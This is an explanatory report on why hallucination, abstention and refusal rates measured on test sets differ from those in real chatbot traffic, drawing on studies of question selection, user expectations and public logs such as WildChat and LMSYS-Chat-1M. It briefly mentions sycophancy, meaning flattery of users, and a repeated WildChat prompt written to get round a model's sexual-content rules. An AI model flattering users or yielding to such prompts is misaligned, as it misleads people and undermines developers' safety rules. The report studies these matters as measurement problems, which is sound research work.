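# Comparing hallucination, abstention and refusal in tests with real chatbot use

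## What is being compared: induced and everyday failures of knowledge

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let people converse with such a model, and people use them for drafting, programming, homework and many factual questions. No model can answer everything. When a model cannot answer a question, its reply may contain an invented answer or a statement that it does not have one.

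Developers and academic researchers mostly measure these behaviours with test sets, which are fixed collections of questions written or selected because models often fail on them. The resulting percentages do not show how often the same behaviours occur in public use. For example, a model that gives wrong answers to 40% of test questions may have a different error rate when it answers the public. Measuring that rate requires evidence from traffic, the stream of real conversations that a deployed model handles.

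This report compares a model's induced behaviour with its deployment behaviour. Induced behaviour is what the model does on prompts (messages to the model) that someone chose or built to push it past its knowledge. Deployment behaviour is what it does in ordinary use, on prompts that users send for their own reasons.

### The knowledge boundary and what happens at it

The knowledge boundary is the line between what a model can answer reliably and what it cannot. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, treats a piece of knowledge as the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. A tester tries only some of those pairs. Knowledge lies inside the "outward" boundary if the model produces the right answer, with a probability above some threshold, for every phrasing the tester tried. It lies inside the "parametric" boundary if at least one possible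 phrasing would produce the right answer. Knowledge between the two boundaries is stored in the model, but the model produces it only when the question is phrased suitably. The boundary that a test finds therefore depends on the test's wording and may differ for users, who phrase questions in their own way.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the researcher Adam Kalai's team asked a widely used chatbot for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and it gave three different titles, all wrong.

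Abstention means declining to give a specific answer because the model does not know or the question cannot be answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A reliable model would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

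Refusal means declining a request because of a rule about what the model should do, whether or not it could answer. A chatbot that refuses to advise someone on carrying out a violent attack may well have the information. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, requires its models to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that helps only as far as safety policy allows.

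Not all researchers use the words this way. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, count refusing because of potential harm as a form of abstention, while Kirichenko and colleagues set policy refusals apart and study only questions that have no definite answer. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, define hallucination broadly enough to include replies that do not fit the request. In one of their examples, a user asked how to make amphetamine and received a short description of the drug. They labelled the reply a hallucination because it did not address the question, though it could equally be read as an indirect refusal. An "abstention rate" or "hallucination rate" in one paper may therefore cover different replies from the rate of the same name in another.

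The behaviours also trade off against one another. A model can give fewer false answers by knowing more or by abstaining more often. In a comparison that OpenAI published, a small GPT-5 model answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while its predecessor answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer model gave fewer wrong answers almost entirely because it abstained on about half of the questions, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

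### How testers induce the failures

The simplest method is to ask about obscure facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010 or on which American station a Canadian reality series first aired. The question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models as they worked, and had to replace any question that none of the models got wrong. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, also looked for obscure material, basing half of their research questions on papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

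Other tests use questions that more stored knowledge would not help a model answer. Some have a false premise, such as why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity (he won it for other work). Kirichenko and colleagues gathered such questions from existing collections, along with questions nobody knows the answer to and questions whose answers changed after the model's training data ended. They also made their own by taking mathematics and science problems that open with a passage of context and deleting that passage. A model might then be asked how many apples remain without being given any information about the apples.

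A tester can also take away something that the model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that earlier models would invent information when a web-browsing tool was unreliable, or answer questions about an image that was not there. OpenAI reproduced both situations by disabling tools or making them return error codes, and by removing every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. A strength of these tests is that they started from failures people had already noticed, but they do not measure how often a tool breaks or an image goes missing in ordinary use.

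In the most extreme form of induction, some researchers instruct a model to write a plausible but false answer. Ren and colleagues use the phrase "deliberately induced" only for this method. The resulting answers can be used to train and check hallucination detectors, but not to measure how often a model hallucinates, because the model is following instructions.

### Why the questions are hard

Testers induce failures partly because everyday ones can be too rare to study. Suppose a chatbot makes a certain kind of false statement in one reply out of 10,000. Someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen replies has about a 90% chance of finding no cases. To collect 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% either way, they would need about a million replies. If a test induces the behaviour 30% of the time, 1,000 questions give about 300 cases, and the tester can start to see what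 they have in common.

Easy tests also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. Wei and colleagues wrote SimpleQA because current models had become too good at older question sets. Within two years, Fan and colleagues were making the same complaint about SimpleQA. With web search, one GPT-5 model answered 95.1% of it correctly, and since about 3% of the questions are flawed, there was little room for improvement. OpenAI's recent models handled its standard test of forbidden content almost perfectly, so it built a harder one from conversations representative of real use, "to provide useful signal".

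These are good reasons, but they mean that the failure rate on such a test depends partly on how the test maker filtered the questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the usual test prompts a "deliberately distorted slice" of possible inputs, which they consider right for stress-testing a model but poor for learning how often something will happen. Tests also change over time. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic redesigned its false-premise test to be harder, and the new results are not comparable with those in its earlier cards.

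### One formula for tests and for traffic

The relation between a test and real use becomes clearer if we write the overall rate of a behaviour as a sum over types of prompt:

overall rate = Σ (share of prompts of that type) × (rate of the behaviour on that type, in a given product setting)

The product setting is everything around the model that affects its replies, including whether it can search the web, the developer's standing instructions, and how long it may reason before replying. The formula applies to tests as well as to real traffic. In a test made up entirely of obscure questions, that type of question has a share of 100%.

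Here is an example with invented numbers, for two models in the same product.

| Type of prompt | Share of traffic | Hallucination rate, model A | Hallucination rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 70% | 2% | 4% |
| Common facts | 25% | 4% | 6% |
| Obscure facts | 5% | 50% | 30% |
| All traffic | 100% | 4.9% | 5.8% |

A test of obscure facts would show model A hallucinating on half of the prompts, but in traffic it does so on about one in twenty. Both rates are correct, because the test covers a type of prompt that makes up a small part of the traffic.

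The rate within a type can differ as well. If model A has web search in the product but not in the test, its rate on obscure facts might fall from 50% to 10%, and its overall rate would then be 2.9%. On the questions that Fan and colleagues wrote, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at an average rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT has browsing on by default, whereas many requests from outside developers' software do not use it, so the same model can run with or without search. Some questions, such as last week's football result, lie past a model's knowledge boundary only when it lacks search.

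Williams and colleagues split the error of their forecasts in much the same way. They isolated the effect of a changed mix of conversations by giving one model conversations from two different periods and holding everything else fixed. They then compared that model's replies in their imitation of the product with its replies in the product itself, to isolate the effect of the setting.

The formula works only if prompts of each type are about as hard in the test as in traffic. A test maker who discards every question that models get right violates this condition, because the "obscure facts" that remain are harder than those in traffic. Narrower types would help, but they leave fewer examples of each. A prompt's type can also depend on the conversation before it. Fan and colleagues found that hallucinations became more common in later turns, as early mistakes carried forward, so the same question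 can belong to a different type when it comes tenth in a conversation.

### Level, direction and ranking

Whether a test "predicts" real use can mean at least three things, and a test may do well on one and badly on another.

*Level* is the rate itself. A test gets the level right if, when it implies that 5% of replies contain a hallucination, about 5% of replies in traffic do. Estimating how many people receive false answers requires this. It is the most demanding standard, because the mix of prompts and the product setting must both be right, or their errors must cancel. If a test overstates the rate by a steady factor, it may be possible to learn that factor from earlier models and correct for it. Williams and colleagues did this for one set of hard prompts by fitting a line between earlier models' test results and the rates later measured in traffic. The correction works only as long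 as that relation remains stable.

*Direction* is whether the behaviour becomes more or less common from one model to the next. A developer about to replace a model may care about this most. A distorted test can still show the direction correctly, and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users), a related problem, provides a fairly clean example. On a fixed set of prompts that could elicit sycophancy, OpenAI scored GPT-4o at 0.145 and its successor at 0.052, a fall of 64%. In a random sample of replies from early trials with real users, prevalence fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The test scores are not shares of replies, so they don't show how common sycophancy was, but they fell by a similar proportion to its prevalence in real use.

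A lower hallucination rate on a test need not mean a lower rate in traffic. In the table above, moving from model A to model B cuts hallucinations on the obscure-facts test from 50% to 30%, but the rate in traffic rises from 4.9% to 5.8% because model B does slightly worse on the prompts people send most often.

*Ranking* is the order of several models, often from different companies, and it is what someone choosing between chatbots wants to know. Each chatbot has its own users and setting, which complicates ranking but mostly doesn't affect comparisons of successive models in one product. Suppose that a second product has the same two models but more obscure questions, 15% of traffic, and correspondingly less writing. Model A's overall rate there is 9.7% and model B's is 8.4%, so the order reverses although neither model has changed. Which model hallucinates less in use therefore depends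 on whose use is measured.

How a test maker selects questions can also bias a ranking. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues kept questions that OpenAI's models had got wrong, which might make those models look worse than their competitors. They checked for this by testing Anthropic's Claude models, which did not score very high either. A large bias is therefore unlikely, but a small one could still reorder models whose scores are close.

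Exact forecasts of levels would also give the direction of change and the ranking. Approximate ones may not, because errors of a factor of two in either direction would make them of little use for predicting a 20% change.

### Claims, responses and conversations

Even with the same model, prompts and setting, two people can report very different rates because they count different things. The rate might be the share of claims that are false, of responses with at least one false claim, or of conversations with at least one such response.

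Suppose a typical response contains 7 factual claims and 2% of claims are false, independently of one another. The chance that all 7 are true is 0.98 to the seventh power, or about 87%, so about 13% of responses contain an error. A conversation with five such responses contains 35 claims, and the chance of at least one error is about 51%. The same chatbot can therefore have an error rate of 2%, 13% or 51%, depending on whether errors are counted per claim, per response or per conversation.

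The share of responses that contain an error also depends on their length. The answers that Fan and colleagues had people check contained about 12 claims each. If 2% of claims are false, about 22% of responses with 12 claims contain an error, compared with 13% of responses with 7. A model that writes longer answers can therefore look worse per response than one that writes shorter answers, even if both are equally accurate per claim. An improvement in one measure may not show up in the other.

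Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but usually wrong. If all the false claims fell in responses where every claim was false, only 2% of responses would contain an error. If no response had more than one false claim, 14% would. Ren and colleagues found some clustering in real conversations. They labelled 400 dialogues of two exchanges each and found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 exchanges (31.4%) and in 163 of the dialogues (40.8%). If the errors had been independent, about 53% of the dialogues would have contained one. Hallucinations occurred in both exchanges of 88 dialogues, more than twice as many as expected by chance. Converting a claim rate into a response rate, or a response rate into a conversation rate, therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster, which may well differ between a test and real use.

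## How users' expectations decide which questions a model receives

A test maker chooses the share of each type of prompt used to calculate the overall rate. In real use, the shares depend on users, who decide what to ask partly by guessing what the chatbot can do.

People tend to ask a chatbot a question only if they are confident enough that it would answer correctly. Otherwise they use a search engine, ask a colleague or let the question go. Those who ask judge the answer and generalise from it to other questions, which affects what they ask next. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a court case, for instance, may stop asking it about case law but go on using it to draft letters.

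Logs contain only the questions that people asked. If few conversations in a log concern case law, an analyst cannot tell whether few users needed help with it or many had decided that asking was pointless. The missing questions are probably not random, since people tend not to ask questions they expect the model to get wrong. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the observed cases differ systematically from the unobserved ones.

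### One model, two error rates

Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 5% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If 70% of the questions it receives are easy and 30% are hard, its overall error rate is 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 60% = 21.5%. Now suppose users get tired of wrong answers and mostly stop asking hard questions, so that 95% of questions are easy and 5% are hard. The error rate falls to 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%, although the model has not changed. A fixed test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions would give an error rate of 32.5% both times.

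How much users benefit from this change depends on what happened to the hard questions. Of every 100 original questions, 70 are easy and 30 are hard. Users can produce the new mix by dropping about 26 of the hard ones and asking nothing in their place. They then avoid about 16 wrong answers but lose about 10 correct ones, and they have to find all 26 answers elsewhere or do without.

A better reputation can lead users to ask harder questions. Suppose the developer releases a new model that errs on 4% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, an improvement on both. Users hear that it is good and go back to asking hard questions.

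| Model | Error rate, traffic 95% easy | Error rate, traffic 70% easy |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (errs on 5% of easy, 60% of hard) | 7.75% | 21.5% |
| Newer model (errs on 4% of easy, 40% of hard) | 5.8% | 14.8% |

The newer model does better in each column. But if the share of easy questions falls from 95% to 70% when it arrives, the error rate in traffic will rise from 7.75% to 14.8%. This rise comes from the change in the mix of questions, whereas in the earlier example the rate rose because model B was worse than model A at common prompts.

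Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put this in a general form. They write a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)),

summed over all questions x. The term t(x, f(x)) is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not. The term h(x | f) is the share of questions that are x when people choose what to ask that particular model. A conventional test replaces h with a fixed set of shares, the same for every model.

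If one model correctly answers every question that another does, and some that the other doesn't, it cannot score lower on any fixed test. Vafa and colleagues prove that it can score lower when people choose the questions. Unless one of the models is always right or always wrong, some pattern of choices gives the weaker model the better record. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first model correctly conclude that it is good for arithmetic and ask it nothing else. Users of the second see it solve multivariable calculus problems, assume that it can do all mathematics, and ask it single-variable calculus questions, which it gets wrong. The proof shows only that such reversals are possible, and how often they happen depends on how people generalise.

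### How people generalise from an answer

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to measure the "human generalization function", their name for the rule by which people turn an observed answer into beliefs about other questions. They drew 16,347 questions from two standard test collections covering 79 tasks, including law, literature and reasoning puzzles. A respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples.

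Most randomly paired questions produced no revision. People who see a model correctly answer a question about a television comedy, for example, learn little about its arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, the researchers ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more such pairs in the next stage. On 492 new pairs, BERT could distinguish a pair that changed beliefs from one that did not about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's earlier answer was correct. People therefore generalise in fairly consistent ways. BERT also predicted that they would revise their beliefs more often after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

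Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that part of the pattern arises because people assume that what is hard for a human is hard for AI. They measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but its errors were unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans. They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict a randomly chosen human's. Expectations of ChatGPT fell as problems got harder for humans, about half as steeply as expectations of a person did. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, although on these problems an easy failure was no more informative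 than a hard one.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their accuracy figures are out of date. Their findings about people may have held up better, and a more recent experiment supports them. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked through grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with what appeared to be a single AI system. The researchers had scripted its answers to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants carried their impressions from one task to the next, although success at grammar checking is little evidence of skill at planning trips. Participants whose estimate of the system's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

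That seems to conflict with the survey, in which people saw no connection between most pairs of questions. This may be because the survey showed respondents a single answer, whereas Biswas and colleagues gave each participant 30 trials with the same system, enough to form a general opinion of it.

Within a task, the participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, prescribes. If users of real chatbots are similarly slow to update, the questions a new model receives in its first weeks will partly reflect their opinions of the old one. An error rate measured just after a release could then drift for months as users' opinions catch up.

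### When difficulty is a poor guide

Judging a chatbot by how hard a question looks would work well enough if models reliably got easy questions right. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, using 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text reformatting. They estimated the percentage of people who would fail each item, calibrated to what people expected.

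Models got more wrong as the items got harder, so human expectations were of some use. But the models also failed on items that people considered very easy, so a user who kept to easy questions would still have met errors. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, and it was almost always right across a wide range of difficulty only on the science questions.

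These results show a relation with difficulty, but Dreyfuss and Raux found none. The range of material may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues used sums with one to 100 digits, while school mathematics problems vary much less in difficulty.

Their paper also describes how a better reputation might lead users to trust models too much. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them for addition. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, so people might reasonably start using them as calculators, then find that they sometimes got "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. This is plausible, but the researchers did not observe it happening, and they note that they had no data on how often any prompt occurs in real use. They also left out models that use outside tools or more elaborate reasoning, so their error rates are a poor guide to the chatbots of 2026.

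Vafa and colleagues tried to estimate the harm from mismatched expectations. They scored how well people could anticipate each of eight models by combining BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored highest for a user who asks whenever a correct answer seems more likely than not. It scored lowest for a cautious user who asks only when at least 99% confident, which the researchers attribute to false confidence in larger models. However, the eight scores for the cautious user ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it seems safer to conclude that GPT-4 lost its advantage than that it was the worst. The researchers also assumed that people would ask whatever they believed the model could answer, and did not observe anyone choosing questions.

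### From a changed belief to the next question

Dreyfuss and Raux came closer to observing that choice in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. One group saw understandable mistakes and the other saw strange ones, though parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, and a discussion of baby food would be a strange one.

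Parents were then offered a link to either the chatbot or a set of parenting articles. Of those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Afterwards, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey. The direction fits the theory, but with so few people the size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiment also measured only whether parents came back, not which questions they asked.

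People who give up on a type of question stop getting evidence about it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a person deciding how much work to hand to an AI system, who sees results only for the tasks handed over and has to rely on belief for the rest. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), which studies systems whose ability varies unpredictably between tasks, similarly finds that when workers use AI only where they think it is safe, what they learn about it depends on which tasks they choose to give it. Users who trust a model too much can correct their view because they keep asking and may notice its mistakes, but too little trust can last indefinitely. For example, someone who saw a chatbot fail at arithmetic in 2023 and never tried again has no reason to think that anything has changed.

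Users may learn faster to avoid questions on which a model abstains than questions on which it hallucinates, because an abstention is obvious, whereas a fluent false answer can pass unnoticed (a later section covers how often users notice errors). Real traffic would then contain fewer abstentions, relative to hallucinations, than a test made of the questions people originally had. The experiments above do not test this inference, since none of them compared people's reactions to the two behaviours.

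### Cues from the product

Users also take hints from the product itself. Dreyfuss and Raux tested one such hint, a human-like presentation, in a longer experiment with 117 people. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI system, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use AI only for the hard problems.

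When the AI system had a name and typed out its answers as ChatGPT does, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% did, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. The system was equally accurate in both versions, but participants gave it different problems.

When users choose from a menu of models, called a model picker, their choices affect which questions each model receives. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on a sample of Claude conversations from February 2026, found that paying users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. The default was a model from the cheaper Sonnet class, so users had to switch to Opus deliberately. Some may have switched because they thought Opus was better at hard tasks,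 and others may have stayed with Sonnet to keep within their usage limits. If the stronger model receives harder questions for either reason, its error rate in logs could be higher than the weaker model's, which would make it look worse even though it would do better on any given question.

Other cues may also affect what people ask, though this is conjecture. People who see a search button might expect the chatbot to find recent information, and so ask it more about yesterday's news. Search would also make the answers to such questions more accurate. The extra questions about news would raise the overall error rate while the better answers would lower it, so comparing the rate before and after search was added could understate how much search helps with any particular question. A permanent warning that the chatbot makes mistakes might lead people to ask questions whose answers they can check,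 or they might stop noticing it after a week.

### Habits, learning and new arrivals

Logs that follow the same people over time can show whether users change what they ask. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) examined six months of 2024 conversations from about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine. They compared these with a random sample of conversations from the same period, using a language model to label what each user wanted. Both samples excluded anyone who had used the product in the first three months of the year, so most users in them were probably new to it.

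| Purpose of conversation | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| More complex research | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Writing text | 6.1% | 11.6% |

The overall mix of purposes shifted because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Individual users hardly changed, so the shift is little evidence that they outgrew search-engine habits such as asking a chatbot to find a website. Those who used the product least showed no significant change in their purposes, and the changes among heavier users were mostly much smaller than those in the table. Hicke and Tomlinson did find that users pursued 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. This could be because users settled on what worked for them or because they ran out of things to try.

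This counts against the simplest version of the process, in which each user steadily learns what to ask, but it does not rule out learning on a finer scale. The researchers sorted conversations into nine purposes and thirty subjects, so someone who stopped asking about obscure history but kept asking about famous events would not have changed category.

Users' wording seems to be as persistent as their purposes. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined the opening messages of about 140,000 ChatGPT conversations by 7,955 users, recorded with their consent in 2023 and 2024. It separated what people requested from how they phrased it, and found that phrasing settled within a handful of conversations. Users were 5 to 50 times more likely to repeat patterns from their earliest conversations. Since a model may produce a fact in response to one phrasing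 and not another, these early habits could determine how often a user meets the model's knowledge boundary. People began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which suggests that a new model can disrupt habits. The paper cautions that its data cannot establish causes, and it excludes direct factual questions, which matter most for hallucination.

Newcomers also changed the mix of questions on Claude. Anthropic reports that a rise in sign-ups around February 2026 brought in more casual users, and that simple factual questions, such as those about sports results and the weather, became more common. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations in three months, although part of the shift came from students being on holiday. A growing reputation therefore does not necessarily bring harder questions. However, a model without web search cannot answer some questions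 that are simple for a person, such as what last night's score was.

The same report found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was 3 points when Anthropic compared users doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points after it also controlled for country, type of use and choice of model. Long-standing users may have learned how to ask and what to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also have been better at it from the beginning, as the most active Bing Copilot users were, and that people whom Claude disappointed may have left, which would remove their failures from the long-standing group. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded.

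The experiments measured how people revise their beliefs and whether they then choose AI for a task, but most of them used hypothetical or scripted systems. The logs recorded changes in the mix of questions, but not what anyone believed. We can therefore only infer that beliefs cause those changes, and any estimate of how many questions people decided not to ask, or how hard those were, is also an inference. To measure these links, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record the questions they took elsewhere as well as the ones they typed into the chatbot. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing everyday tasks to AI agents, proposes part of this as future work. It suggests tracking whether people keep the same limits on AI after it has succeeded or failed for them. Its own respondents judged imagined situations, and it warns that their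 preferences might change once they experienced real errors.

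## Which conversations end up in the sample

Researchers see very few of the questions that people type into chatbots. They can study a conversation only if the product stores it and the user has agreed to let others use it. Whoever holds the conversations may delete personal details or offensive material before sharing them. Researchers then tend to discard conversations that are long, in other languages, or on topics where they cannot easily judge an answer, so the error rate they report applies only to the conversations that remain.

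Each of these losses can produce a selection effect, because language, length and topic can all affect how often a model goes wrong.

### Two public logs

Companies seldom publish their users' conversations, so outside researchers mostly rely on two collections that academics made by running free chatbots. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations from a website where visitors could talk to any of 25 models, or to two at once to compare them. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes another million, from two chatbots that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These chatbots were on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share models and data, and anyone could use them free in return for letting the researchers publish the conversations.

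| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Internet addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Models | 25, with Vicuna-13B in 49% of conversations | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average user message | 70 tokens (words or parts of words) | 296 tokens |
| Text in English | 78% | 53% |
| User messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged | 3.1% (in a sample) | 6.1% |

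Zheng and colleagues think that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. The site published rankings of the models to keep people interested, and its default was Vicuna-13B, a small model built by members of the same team. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which draws on both logs, describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as having more edge cases and badly defined tasks, and WildChat as closer to real needs. People who are testing a chatbot may well ask it riddles and trick questions, so a model probably hallucinates more often for them than for people who want something done. Some of the "users" may have been scripts, since Zheng and colleagues sorted 100,000 conversations into 20 topics and found that two of the topics contained many prompts written to the same template.

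WildChat's users were also atypical. Zhao and colleagues expect that most had some connection with computing because of where the chatbots were hosted. They also expect that links on Reddit brought in particular communities. About 22% of the IP addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. The researchers' budget affected the mix of models, since they couldn't fund the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 and suspended it.

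Before they could type anything, users had to agree to general terms and then separately to publication, which probably kept out confidential work and some personal questions. But nobody needed an account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make elsewhere. Most of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual. The tool flagged only 0.16% of messages in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that, as *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) explains, users chose to share through a browser extension. People may make such requests less often in ChatGPT itself, or they may not share the results. Either way, the share of requests that a model might refuse differs between the two collections by a factor of nearly 40.

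To protect people's identities, Zheng and colleagues also tried to drop conversations containing personal information, while Zhao and colleagues used software to delete names, phone numbers, web addresses and similar details. If the software deletes the name from a question about a person, nobody can later check whether the answer was right.

Few WildChat conversations are about facts. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62% of those in English opened with a request for help or creative writing, and 6% with a request for factual information. A hallucination rate averaged over the whole log would mostly reflect the requests for help or creative writing.

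The conversations are also short. About 59% consist of one message and one reply, and 3% of the roughly 100,000 that Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew at random for *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* were a single greeting. They still found WildChat a useful rough guide to misbehaviour in ChatGPT, which a later section covers. Only 3.7% of conversations run past ten exchanges, but these have at least 11 replies each, against an average of about 2.5, so they contain at least 16% of all replies. A researcher who labels one reply per conversation will give too little weight to these long conversations, where early mistakes have the most time to carry forward. Williams and colleagues avoid this in their work at OpenAI by drawing user messages at random instead of conversations.

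A few heavy users can dominate a log. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that the chatbots did not have the usage limits of an ordinary ChatGPT account. One prompt written to get round the model's rules on sexual content appears 3,903 times in WildChat but comes from only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. Analysts can spot such repetition because WildChat includes scrambled internet addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers or dates, as *RAW* (2026) points out, so nobody can tell whether 100 hallucinations in it involved 100 people or one.

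A larger release of WildChat extends to July 2025 and includes newer models such as GPT-4o. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public version contains only conversations not flagged as toxic, so it probably contains fewer refusals. Hicke and Tomlinson, who used it alongside their Bing Copilot data, found huge spikes in daily activity that did not look like conversation, and kept only the data from before September 2024. These spikes make the newest data, which would be the most useful for studying recent models, the hardest to use.

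### From a million dialogues to 400

Ren and colleagues took the 400 labelled dialogues in their test set, AuthenHallu, from the chat log LMSYS-Chat-1M. They found that 31.4% of the replies contained a hallucination, but they had selected only one in every 2,500 dialogues in the log, and not at random.

They kept only English dialogues with exactly two exchanges. They dropped any with redacted details such as names, any that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and any with a user message shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. They also removed duplicates and incomplete dialogues, which left about 48,000. They then used software to group the opening messages into 45 clusters by similarity, and discarded clusters that mainly involved writing stories or code. That left 24 clusters and about 25,600 dialogues. Finally, they chose 400 dialogues, dividing them among the clusters in proportion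 to size and taking those nearest each cluster's centre.

Nobody has labelled the discarded dialogues, so the effect of each step on the rate is partly guesswork.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts 777,453 English conversations in the log, so keeping only English conversations removes about 22% of the log. This probably lowers the hallucination rate in the sample, if the models of 2023 had less factual knowledge in other languages.

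Redaction probably also lowers the hallucination rate, because it removes questions about people. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) asked 15 models about people, places and things that WildChat users had mentioned, and checked the answers against web pages. For 14 of the models, claims about people lacked support more often than claims overall. For GPT-3.5, 20% of claims about people lacked support, compared with 11% overall.

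Requiring exactly two exchanges removes long conversations, which probably lowers the rate. It also removes everyone who left after one reply, whether satisfied or fed up, which could raise or lower the rate.

Zheng and colleagues report that about 5% of conversations were flagged, mostly for sexual content, where there are few facts to get wrong. A safety filter that removes these conversations probably raises the hallucination rate slightly. Even if none of them contained hallucinations, removing them would raise a rate of 30% only to 31.6%. The filter affects the refusal rate much more, because it discards many of the requests that a model might refuse. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from 478,498 English conversations in WildChat and excludes those that the model refused immediately, as well as explicit and adversarial ones, before sampling 100,000. That may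 be sensible for a study of substantive conversations, but the sample cannot be used to measure how often the model refused.

Dropping the shortest messages from the sample raises the hallucination rate, because a model has little chance to say anything false in reply to "hi". Dropping the longest may lower it, since a long message gives a model more to misread.

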